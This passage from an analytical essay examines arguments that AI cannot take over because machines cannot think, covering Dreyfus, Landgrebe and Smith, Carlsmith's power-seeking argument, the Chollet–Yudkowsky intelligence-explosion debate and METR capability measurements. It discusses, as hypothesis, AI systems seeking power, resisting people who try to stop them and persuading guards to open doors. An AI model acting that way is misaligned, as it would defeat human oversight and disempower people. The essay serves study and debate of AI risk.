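# Arguments that AI cannot take over because machines cannot think, and the replies to them

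## Why some philosophers say machines cannot take over

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain irreversible control over human affairs, either suddenly or gradually. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI consider a takeover an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Some philosophers and scientists argue that this danger does not exist because machines can never have human intelligence, understanding or will, and nothing that lacks these could rule over people. The best-known statement of this view is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) by Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith, who hold that no computer can emulate the human mind.

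The view goes back to Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), a philosopher at Berkeley who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards. Dreyfus wrote mainly about the limits of computers. It was mostly later writers who concluded that people need not fear them.

### Dreyfus and his successors

In the 1960s AI researchers hoped to build intelligence out of facts and rules, which programmers would write down as explicit statements and a machine would combine by logic. Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that human skill does not consist of such statements, because it depends on having a body, being in a situation and belonging to a culture. For example, someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake tastes, for a moment, neither. The sensation makes sense only once the drinker guesses the whole correctly, and the drinker tries "milk" before "gasoline" because the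 setting is a meal. A computer had to build up to the whole from separate, fixed data instead. Dreyfus also argued that rules play only a limited part in orderly behaviour, as when traffic law permits some movements, forbids others and leaves the rest to the driver. On his account, a person's needs determine which facts matter, and people often find out what they needed only when they get it, so nobody could write those needs into a machine beforehand as a list of objectives.

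Twenty years later, Dreyfus (1992) restated the point in terms of know-how in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre, while a grandmaster sees at once what to do. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously, any more than a cyclist rides on invisible training wheels. By then many researchers had turned to neural networks, programs that adjust numerical connections until they give the right answers to a set of examples. Dreyfus welcomed the networks as evidence against the rule-based picture but doubted that they would generalise as people do. He retold the story of an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees but had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones by whether there were shadows. He considered reinforcement learning, in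 which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, a small step in the right direction. But a programmer has to specify the reward, whereas people judge how well they are doing by their needs and emotions, which may depend on "a biological body socialized into a culture".

Dreyfus offered this as a forecast, not a proof. In the 1992 introduction, he grants that nobody has shown even rule-based AI to be impossible, and that engineers might in principle copy some of the brain's mechanisms in restricted domains, but he calls substantial progress of that kind "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Some of his forecasts have proved wrong. In 1972 he wrote that no one knew how to begin building a versatile machine that types from dictation, and that further progress was unlikely, but phones now do this. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland discusses this record in *Computers Will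 Not Acquire General Intelligence, but May Still Rule the World* (2024). He reports a jibe by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, that the 1972 book should have had a title about what rule-based systems *without learning* can't do. Fjelland nonetheless thinks Dreyfus was basically right, and sees in ChatGPT the same weaknesses that Dreyfus pointed out fifty years earlier.

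In 2012 Dreyfus criticized forecasts of a "singularity", the point at which machines surpass people and keep improving without them. He said the forecasters committed a "first-step fallacy" by assuming that early success meant they were on the way to the final goal. A later essay in the same spirit, *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, compares this to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon, which gets slightly nearer but will never arrive that way. The warning is sound, but it only removes one reason to expect human-level machines and gives no reason to think they are impossible.

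Since about 2016, several writers have developed this line of argument. They can be called "neo-Dreyfusian" if, like Dreyfus, they hold that intelligence depends on a body, a situation, a culture or a life that computers lack. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that because intelligence is situated, we should not expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. In 2019 the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, which computers do, from judgment, which they do not. Fjelland places Landgrebe and Barry Smith in the same tradition, although they mention Dreyfus only in passing and reason from mathematics. They argue against the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. *In Our Own Image* (2024)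 summarises their book as arguing that digital systems can execute only what mathematics can simulate, and that mathematics cannot fully simulate the world or human behaviour in it. This is an impossibility argument, one that says machines cannot have some particular mental capacity however much technology improves, and it claims more than Dreyfus did.

### What AI risk researchers fear

The fear reached a wide public through a one-sentence statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May 2023. The signatories called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as Russell, Norvig, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders of Meta. The statement shows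 that the worry is common among people who build AI, but it does not include an explanation of how AI would cause extinction or what sort of machine could do so.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a dangerous AI system by three properties. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion. It does *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans towards objectives on the basis of models of the world. It has *strategic awareness* if those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

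The three properties matter together because a system that plans and understands what power is good for might work against people who want to stop it, since power helps with almost any objective (the thesis of instrumental convergence). A nuclear meltdown does great damage, but the contamination does not try to spread or escape the clean-up. Carlsmith's argument then has six steps: (1) by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems; (2) there are strong incentives to do so; (3) it is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in high-impact ways; (5) the problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) this is an existential catastrophe. He put the chance that all six hold at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10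 per cent a year later, but these are subjective estimates that he calls highly unstable.

When Carlsmith calls a system more intelligent than humans, he means only that it is better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or feeling. He notes that one thing can be better than another on many dimensions at once, as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack, and he invites readers who dislike the word "intelligence" to use the list instead. Defining intelligence this way is an old practice in the field. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to start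 the present debate, also defines its subject by cognitive performance. The useful notion for discussing risk is therefore a catastrophic capability, an ability that could cause or enable a global disaster, described by what the system can do, not how it does it.

Two of Carlsmith's three terms do sound mental, however, and a neo-Dreyfusian can challenge them. Fjelland, following Brian Cantwell Smith, holds that a computer is not in the world and so cannot, even in principle, tell an object from a representation of it. If that is right, a machine's "model of the world" may not be a model of anything. Carlsmith would probably reply that the definition requires only that the model be accurate enough to guide plans that work, whether or not it deserves the word "understanding".

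### What the peer-reviewed literature assumes

Some writers on existential risk are less careful to leave the inner life out of it. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature's background assumptions. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, the two main indexes of scholarly journals, in September 2024 and found 233 entries. After they removed duplicates and papers only loosely about the subject, 81 remained. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a common list of questions.

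Bareis and colleagues found that the papers describe dangerous AI in two quite different ways. Some list abilities. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for instance, writes that such systems would presumably have to surpass humans in strategically important domains such as planning, persuasion, hacking and science, and be reasonably competent in many others, which is close to Carlsmith's view. But "a considerable proportion" of the papers tie the loss of control to consciousness, sentience, self-awareness or moral feeling. One author defines an intelligent machine as a sentient one, and another expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues complain that these authors tend to take machine consciousness for granted, though philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed its possibility for decades, and that AGI remains ill-defined throughout the papers.

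The reviewers also found that estimates of dates and probabilities are very common. One paper argues that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another puts a 5 per cent chance on AGI within a few years. Hardly any papers discuss the chips, money, data centres and politics that such a future would depend on. One exception is the work of the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that growth in machine intelligence will be limited by resources and the laws of physics. The reviewers conclude that the futures in this literature are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritise.

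This criticism does not affect both groups of papers equally. A scenario in which the danger comes from a conscious machine assumes that computation can produce consciousness, so an argument that this is impossible would defeat it. Scenarios based on hacking and persuasion don't need that assumption. The reviewers have other objections to those, chiefly that success in games and benchmarks is weak evidence of general ability, and that AI development has material limits. These objections are about evidence and economics, and would be just as strong or weak if machines had minds. The reviewers describe the size of each group in words and give no counts, so readers can't tell whether the papers about sentience are a third of the total or a tenth. Their search also did not cover books and self-published reports, where much of the debate takes place.

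### The inference and its two premises

The argument from the limits of machines to the absence of danger has a simple form. Let X be some mental capacity:

1. A takeover requires X.
2. Machines cannot have X.
3. So there will be no takeover.

The form is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The writers discussed above suggest at least five candidates for X:

- General intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith hold that AGI is mathematically impossible.
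- Situated understanding, the sense of what matters here and now that Dreyfus traced to a body, a situation and a culture.
- Will. Landgrebe and Smith's second reason for dismissing a robot revolt, after the absence of superintelligence, is that robots will have no will of their own.
- Judgment, in Brian Cantwell Smith's sense of answering responsibly to the world and not just calculating over representations of it.
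- Mastery of language. Landgrebe and Smith point out that even the right length for a pause in conversation depends on the whole situation, including whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a quarrel among Parisian intellectuals.

Critics can reject either premise. They can reject the second by arguing that machines can have X. Chalmers does this for general intelligence, arguing (as Fjelland reports it) that the brain is itself a machine and that people will therefore be able to emulate it. Russell and Norvig's jibe also targets the second premise, since it amounts to saying that Dreyfus had described the limits of only one technique. Critics can instead reject the first premise by arguing that a takeover could happen without X, even if they agree with everything Dreyfus or Landgrebe and Smith wrote about the mind.

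A philosopher can have a low opinion of machine minds and still fear what machines will bring. Fjelland is the clearest example. He endorses the argument that AGI is impossible but rejects the book's title, asking whether ruling the world requires general intelligence. He suggests that the politicians of the last decade give reason to doubt it. He does not mean "rule" literally, and has in mind a slower loss of human skills, among other things. Dreyfus had already expressed a similar fear in 1972. His chapter grounding intelligence in human needs ends with a warning that people may come to think of themselves on the model of computers, so that the risk is "subintelligent human beings", not superintelligent computers. One may think this the wrong danger to worry about, but it does not depend on machines being able to think.

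The premises also have to use X in the same sense. If X is general intelligence, understood as matching people at everything they do, the second premise has its best chance of being true, but the first becomes doubtful, because Carlsmith's systems need to beat the best humans only at *some* set of tasks that bring power. If X means just Carlsmith's three properties, the first premise becomes much more secure, at least for the kind of takeover he describes. But the second premise is then the claim that no machine will ever outdo people at strategy, science or persuasion while planning with a good enough model of the world, and an argument about complete emulation of the mind does not obviously establish that. The conclusion also depends on how strong "cannot" is. Dreyfus's doubts about the foreseeable future would support, at most, the conclusion that there will be no takeover soon.

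The Dreyfusian tradition can still apply when capability is defined by performance, because Dreyfus predicted that computers would fail at translation, pattern recognition and understanding a child's story for lack of the understanding those tasks demand. A present-day follower can argue that a machine that only calculates will also sooner or later fail at running a campaign or talking a guard into opening a door, since both require skill in dealing with people in changing situations. This is the most promising way to connect the two premises, but it makes the argument depend on evidence about what machines actually manage to do. A critic who grants the performance and denies only that there is real understanding behind it avoids that test, but then has no reason left to expect the machine to fail.

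## François Chollet and Eliezer Yudkowsky on intelligence explosion, 2017

I. J. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, so each machine could build a better successor until human intelligence was far behind. Such an intelligence explosion would make a sudden takeover much easier to imagine, because people would have little time to notice and correct a problem.

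In November 2017 François Chollet, the engineer who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for the machine that would start an intelligence explosion, responded in December with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He quotes Chollet's essay passage by passage and answers each one. He asks only whether Chollet's arguments are valid, and does not try to make the whole case for an explosion.

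### Chollet's argument

Chollet thinks people who expect an explosion picture intelligence as a "brain in jar" that could grow without limit whatever its surroundings. In his view, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and the rest of the system limits what the brain can do. A new human brain put into the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. Children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence and cannot learn a language later. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words, and no writing.

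Chollet therefore argues that nobody can raise intelligence indefinitely by improving the brain alone, just as nobody can raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. He adds that people with extremely high IQs do not gain extreme power or solve the great outstanding problems, which he would expect them to do if brains were what limited us.

Chollet also argues from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems does better than chance across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialized for the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is specialized for the problem of being an octopus.

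Chollet thinks self-improvement is common and harmless. Better manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, empires use their conquests to conquer more, and investors reinvest their gains. These processes don't explode, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks and rivals react. Scientists also build on earlier science, yet he thinks physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields.

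Chollet's argument resembles that of Dreyfus, who thought computers lacked a body, a situation and a culture. But Chollet builds learning systems for a living, and he argues from optimisation theory, biology and the history of technology. He also claims less than Dreyfus did about the limits of machines. He expects that civilisation as a whole may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any single human, but he denies that such a brain could then design a better one by itself. If he is right, a sudden takeover becomes much less likely, but not a gradual one, because people could still hand over control bit by bit to machines that improve at an ordinary pace.

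### The no free lunch theorem and a coin

Yudkowsky's most detailed answer concerns the theorem, and a small example shows why it is true. Suppose all eight possible sequences of three coin flips are equally likely, and the first two flips come up heads. Only two of the eight sequences start that way, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so any prediction of the third flip has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The same holds after a thousand heads in a row, because a thousand heads followed by a tail is exactly as likely as a thousand and one heads. If every sequence is equally likely, no method of prediction beats guessing.

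Now suppose instead that the coin has a fixed but unknown tendency to come up heads, and that at the start every tendency between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the right prediction. After M heads and N tails, the odds on heads against tails are (M + 1) to (N + 1), which makes the probability of heads

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Under Laplace's rule, the odds of heads are 1 to 1 before any flips. After four heads and no tails they are 5 to 1, so the chance of tails is 1/6, not zero. After 150 heads and 75 tails they are 151 to 76, or about a two-thirds chance of heads. If the coin comes up heads 73 times in the first 100 flips, the rule gives 74/102, or 72.5 per cent. If the true figure is 73 per cent, someone who assumed that from the start would have an advantage only in the early flips. The same assumption would do very badly with a coin that comes up heads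 7 per cent of the time, whereas Laplace's rule works for both coins.

Laplace's rule has a small disadvantage when there is nothing to learn. One way to score a series of predictions is to multiply the probabilities they gave to what happened. If a thousand flips split evenly, Laplace's rule scores about 25 times worse than predicting 50–50 every time, but if 730 of them are heads, it scores more than 10<sup>46</sup> times better.

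Other methods are more general than Laplace's rule. On the sequence HTTHTTHTT, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads moves towards one third, whereas a person sees the pattern and predicts the next flip with near certainty. Solomonoff induction is at the most general end of the range. This idealised method considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, but no real computer could carry it out.

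The theorem therefore has little bearing on the real world. It averages over all possible problems, almost all of which have no structure that anyone could learn, whereas the real world is full of structure. An electron has the same charge today as it had yesterday, and astronauts could work on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived, because induction works there too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom MIRI quotes, called it "not a promising sign" to cite the theorem as a limit on AI. Yudkowsky is clearly right on this point. Chollet can still argue that human intelligence is quite specialised, but he needs evidence about humans and machines to show it.

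### Octopuses, feral children and Go

Chollet offers the octopus as such evidence. In Yudkowsky's coin analogy, the part of the brain that controls movement might be like a rule that always predicts heads with 73 per cent probability, or like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73 per cent but can learn. Yudkowsky says that such a learner could get down to 7 per cent after another thousand flips, but this is too optimistic. With 70 heads in those thousand flips, the rule gives 143/1,100, or 13 per cent, and it needs about 6,500 flips to come within one point of 7 per cent. Strong built-in expectations do slow learning down, as Chollet thinks, but they need not prevent it.

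Yudkowsky also doubts that the example matters much. People could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes, or they could train a neural network to move the arms for them, and an AI could do the same. A learner needs some experience of a new body, but this does not show that it needs a lot. He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to master an octopus body.

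He answers the argument from feral children in a similar way. The part of the brain that handles vision also develops badly without light in childhood, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Evolution tends to rely on whatever is always present, and human children have always had other people around them. The case of feral children therefore shows what human brains happen to need, but not how much of intelligence has to come from a culture. It also doesn't limit engineers, who build with steel and wheels although no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs.

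Yudkowsky's best example is the game of Go. Human players learn from a tradition built up over many generations, and nobody could reinvent it alone and then beat a professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and far surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself. In Go, then, a machine did without the culture that people need, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why a later system could not do the same for reasoning and scientific research.

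Go may be a poor guide to other problems, however. It has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and every game ends with a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each result. A scientist choosing what to study next may not find out for years whether the choice was good. Yudkowsky anticipated that someone might draw a sharp line between Go and the problems that people solve, and replied that nobody had yet given an argument for one. The obvious place to draw it is between tasks that have a quick, reliable score and tasks that don't, and this distinction has become central to the debate.

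Yudkowsky argues that Chollet's reasoning from IQ would also imply that no human could reach the Moon, since chimpanzees too depend on a body and an environment, and the cleverest of them do not build rockets. All humans have brains of nearly the same size and design, so the achievements of the cleverest are little evidence of what a very different mind could do. This is a good answer to the claim that surroundings keep intelligence within narrow limits. It is a weaker answer on the speed of an intelligence explosion, because humans took a very long time to get from the savannah to the Moon, and they did it by accumulating culture, as Chollet would expect.

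### Bottlenecks and growth

The speed of self-improvement depends on how much each gain helps with the next. Let A stand for the ability of AI systems, and suppose that A grows at a rate proportional to A<sup>k</sup>. If k = 0, earlier gains do not help and progress is linear. If k = 1, progress is exponential and ability doubles at regular intervals. If k is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With k = 1.5, for example, it takes about 71 per cent as long, so in this model infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first. In reality something would stop the growth, but perhaps only after a great many doublings.

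Chollet says that self-improving systems show linear or S-shaped progress and cannot grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky replies that world GDP has grown exponentially, and that people often find ways round bottlenecks, which is why the economy did not run out of wheat in 1200. This refutes Chollet's general claim. But an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes over twenty years to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Yudkowsky's argument requires AI research to have much stronger or faster feedback than the economy, and GDP growth cannot show that it would.

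Yudkowsky also expects substantial bottlenecks, but he and Chollet disagree about how much they would slow progress. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers, Yudkowsky guesses that progress would be perhaps 50 times faster. If they thought at the usual speed but had processors a thousand times faster, he guesses it would be at most 5 times faster. He agrees that science has recently progressed at a roughly constant rate, but he blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a single machine to have that problem.

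Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether one mind could design AI better than a civilisation. Yudkowsky notes that Garry Kasparov beat thousands of chess players who played as a team online, led by four masters, and suggests that people are bad at combining their thinking because speech is slow. Chollet could reply that Kasparov had learned from generations of other players.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak read Chollet's essay more sympathetically. He agrees that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals great influence, and mentions the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. He also dislikes talk of AI as a new species with a mind of its own, which he compares to seeing gods in the weather. But he disagrees with Chollet about science, which he thinks has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress, as when physicists run computer simulations.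 He argues that even a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. He also sides "with the alarmists" on whether we might build technology that we cannot predict and that does enormous harm.

### Time horizons

In 2017 both sides had to argue from indirect evidence such as chimpanzees, chess and GDP. The best-known direct measurements of AI progress now come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each model six attempts at every task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The time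 horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works alone, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the update, which adds much longer tasks, finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Progress on this measure has therefore been exponential, not linear as Chollet described it, and the doublings seem to have become faster. The value of k can't be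 inferred from these figures, however, because companies also spent far more on chips and data in those years, which may partly explain the faster progress.

The individual time horizon estimates are very uncertain. Cotra, who now works at METR, noted that one model's estimate of about 12 hours had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The trend is more certain, and it matters more here because Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

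A more serious limit is the choice of tasks. Most of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The humans are also new to each task, so a "two-hour" task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knew the project might be much quicker. Models do worse on messier tasks, and considerably worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

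METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up after the first "reasoning" models came out in 2024, but that the gains may be smaller where answers are hard to check. These findings support the distinction between Go and open-ended research, although models are improving at hard-to-score tasks too.

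### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Time horizons measure the product of AI research, but testing Chollet's claim about bottlenecks requires knowing whether AI systems are speeding up the research itself. METR spent three months investigating this inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

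Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public. It also questions how much of a "self" there is in self-improvement.

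Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace does not amount to an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more research despite the shortage of chips for experiments, and the extra research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the first step has turned out much stronger than he expected. On the second step, a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a chip shortage would prevent any large gain from extra labour. But the shortage could still begin to matter later, and some improvements may only appear when companies train larger models. Davidson therefore thinks an explosion is more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

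Forecasters have moved in the same direction. In April 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil expected transformative AI no earlier than 2045 and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). In November 2026 Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, took the sceptical side in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's probability of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 as about 20 per cent. Erdil himself said 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo's probability is above 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could make ten years of progress in six months by continuing to find better ways to use a fixed stock of chips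 and data.

Patel (2026), the podcaster who hosted the debate, had changed his mind two weeks earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he says he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because it is progressing rapidly in areas with checkable answers, such as mathematical proof. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that in September Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. These are personal judgments and may be badly wrong. But few people who follow the evidence closely would now call an explosion impossible, and the sceptic in the November debate gives it roughly a one-in-six chance.

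### Whether there is one scale of intelligence

Chollet has since stopped insisting that there is no general intelligence. In 2019 he proposed a way to define it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that he distinguishes skill, which is what a system can do, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it learns to do new things. Practice and large amounts of data can produce skill without intelligence. By 2024 he held that language models would never be truly intelligent but that other approaches to AI might be, according to Complexity Digest's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024). Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, which makes sense only if AGI is possible.

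On this definition, Chollet could accept all of METR's figures and still deny that models have become more intelligent, since METR measures skill. But the feedback loop requires only skill at AI research. If models can do the research, whether they learned to do it efficiently doesn't affect the speed of progress.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a version of Chollet's original idea that does not need the no free lunch theorem. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many kinds of goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them against one another, so any single score for intelligence is arbitrary. One formula might give a system 3.56 and an equally reasonable one a very different number. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that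 is superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make.

Yudkowsky's series of coin predictors does not answer this. Solomonoff induction is more general than Laplace's rule because it can learn every pattern that Laplace's rule can, and many more. Real minds are rarely related in that way. A person can do a great deal that an octopus cannot, but could not control eight arms as an octopus does.

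Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless there is a scale on which to measure it. A reliable ranking is not enough. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Suppose that four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that progress looks linear. If the testers relabel the scores 2, 4, 8 and 16, the ranking stays the same but progress looks exponential. The value of k in the growth formula also changes with the labels. Neither Chollet's "linear" nor Yudkowsky's "exponential" means anything until someone chooses a unit, such as METR's hours of human work.

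People who fear an intelligence explosion can talk about particular abilities instead of intelligence in general. Yudkowsky was willing to do this in 2017, when he wrote that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses do not, and that anyone who objects to calling this an intelligence gap can call it something else. An explosion could then mean a rapid rise in the ability to do AI research. But they would still need to show that skill in strategy and persuasion would rise at the same rate, and METR's results on judgment are a reason not to assume it.

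Sceptics cannot infer from a machine's silly mistakes that it is harmless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack intelligence. They also relay the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for AI to become humanlike before worrying about superhuman abilities may be caught off guard. A system could be poor at judging philosophical arguments and still be good enough at programming and experiments to speed up its own development. Whether that is possible depends on how much of AI research consists of problems with checkable answers, a question Erdil and Kokotajlo were still discussing at the end of their debate.

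## Landgrebe and Smith: no emulation of the mind, so no machine rule

Chollet denied that an intelligence explosion could happen, but he allowed that civilisation might eventually build artificial brains more intelligent than any single human. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever build even a human-level machine. If they are right, it does not matter how quickly such a machine could improve itself.

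Landgrebe and Smith offer this as good news, and subtitled their book *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. Dormehl (2022) asked in *Why AI will never rule the world* which fear they meant, and Smith named the writings of Bostrom, Chalmers and Elon Musk on the singularity, and a public worry that AI would take over. The University at Buffalo's press release for the first edition, *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), opens with Musk's 2020 forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years on its way to becoming "an immortal dictator". Landgrebe and Smith compare such a machine to a perpetual motion machine, and add that engineers cannot even build a rival to a crow. They do expect that finding new work for people whose jobs machines take over will be a challenge, but they think society will manage it.

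The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), is longer but keeps the core argument. It adds material on practical intelligence, which works unconsciously and for which, Landgrebe and Smith say, no training data could ever exist. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they defended the thesis against newer objections and dismissed as hyperbole the idea that evil, hyperintelligent AI systems will switch off mankind.

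### From a complex brain to a harmless machine

Landgrebe and Smith count a system as AGI if its intelligence equals or exceeds that of human beings, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. The second criterion is a test of performance, so a machine could meet it however it worked inside. Following the philosopher Max Scheler, they define intelligence as the ability to respond suddenly and appropriately, without trial and error, to a situation that is new to both the individual and its species.

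William Rapaport is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument in eight steps:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system.
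4. Mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough to predict their behaviour.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine with intelligence equal to or greater than a human's.
6. So AGI is impossible.
7. So an AGI with greater powers than a human's is impossible too.
8. So there will be no singularity, and machines will never rule the world.

In Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a fully complex system has seven features:

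- Its boundaries and its kinds of parts change over time.
- Its parts interact in different ways, depending on what they are.
- Several basic physical forces act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, so averages do not reveal the path it will take.
- A supply of energy from outside keeps it from settling down.
- Its behaviour depends on a context that keeps changing.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

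A logic system, such as a computer, has none of these features, and engineers can predict it with logic and the equations of physics. Landgrebe and Smith say we lack "adequate and synoptic" models of complex systems. A synoptic model is one that engineers could use to build or emulate the system, and it is adequate if its errors don't matter for their purpose.

Landgrebe and Smith now rely most on non-ergodicity, which they illustrate with a gamble. In each round, a coin toss decides whether a player's money grows by 50 per cent or shrinks by 40 per cent. The average growth factor is 1.05, so if a great many people each start with £100 and play 100 rounds, their average holding should be about £13,000. But a few enormous winners account for that average. A player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 ends up with about 52 pence, because each win and loss together multiply their money by 1.5 × 0.6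 = 0.9.

Landgrebe and Smith see a related problem in machine learning. A program that has learned from examples will reliably do well on new cases only if these come from the same distribution as the examples. Human life keeps producing cases that do not, so excellent results in training do not guarantee success later. They are right about this, but a machine may still succeed without a guarantee. People have no such guarantee either, since they also learn from a past that the future may not resemble.

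### Whether emulation is the only way

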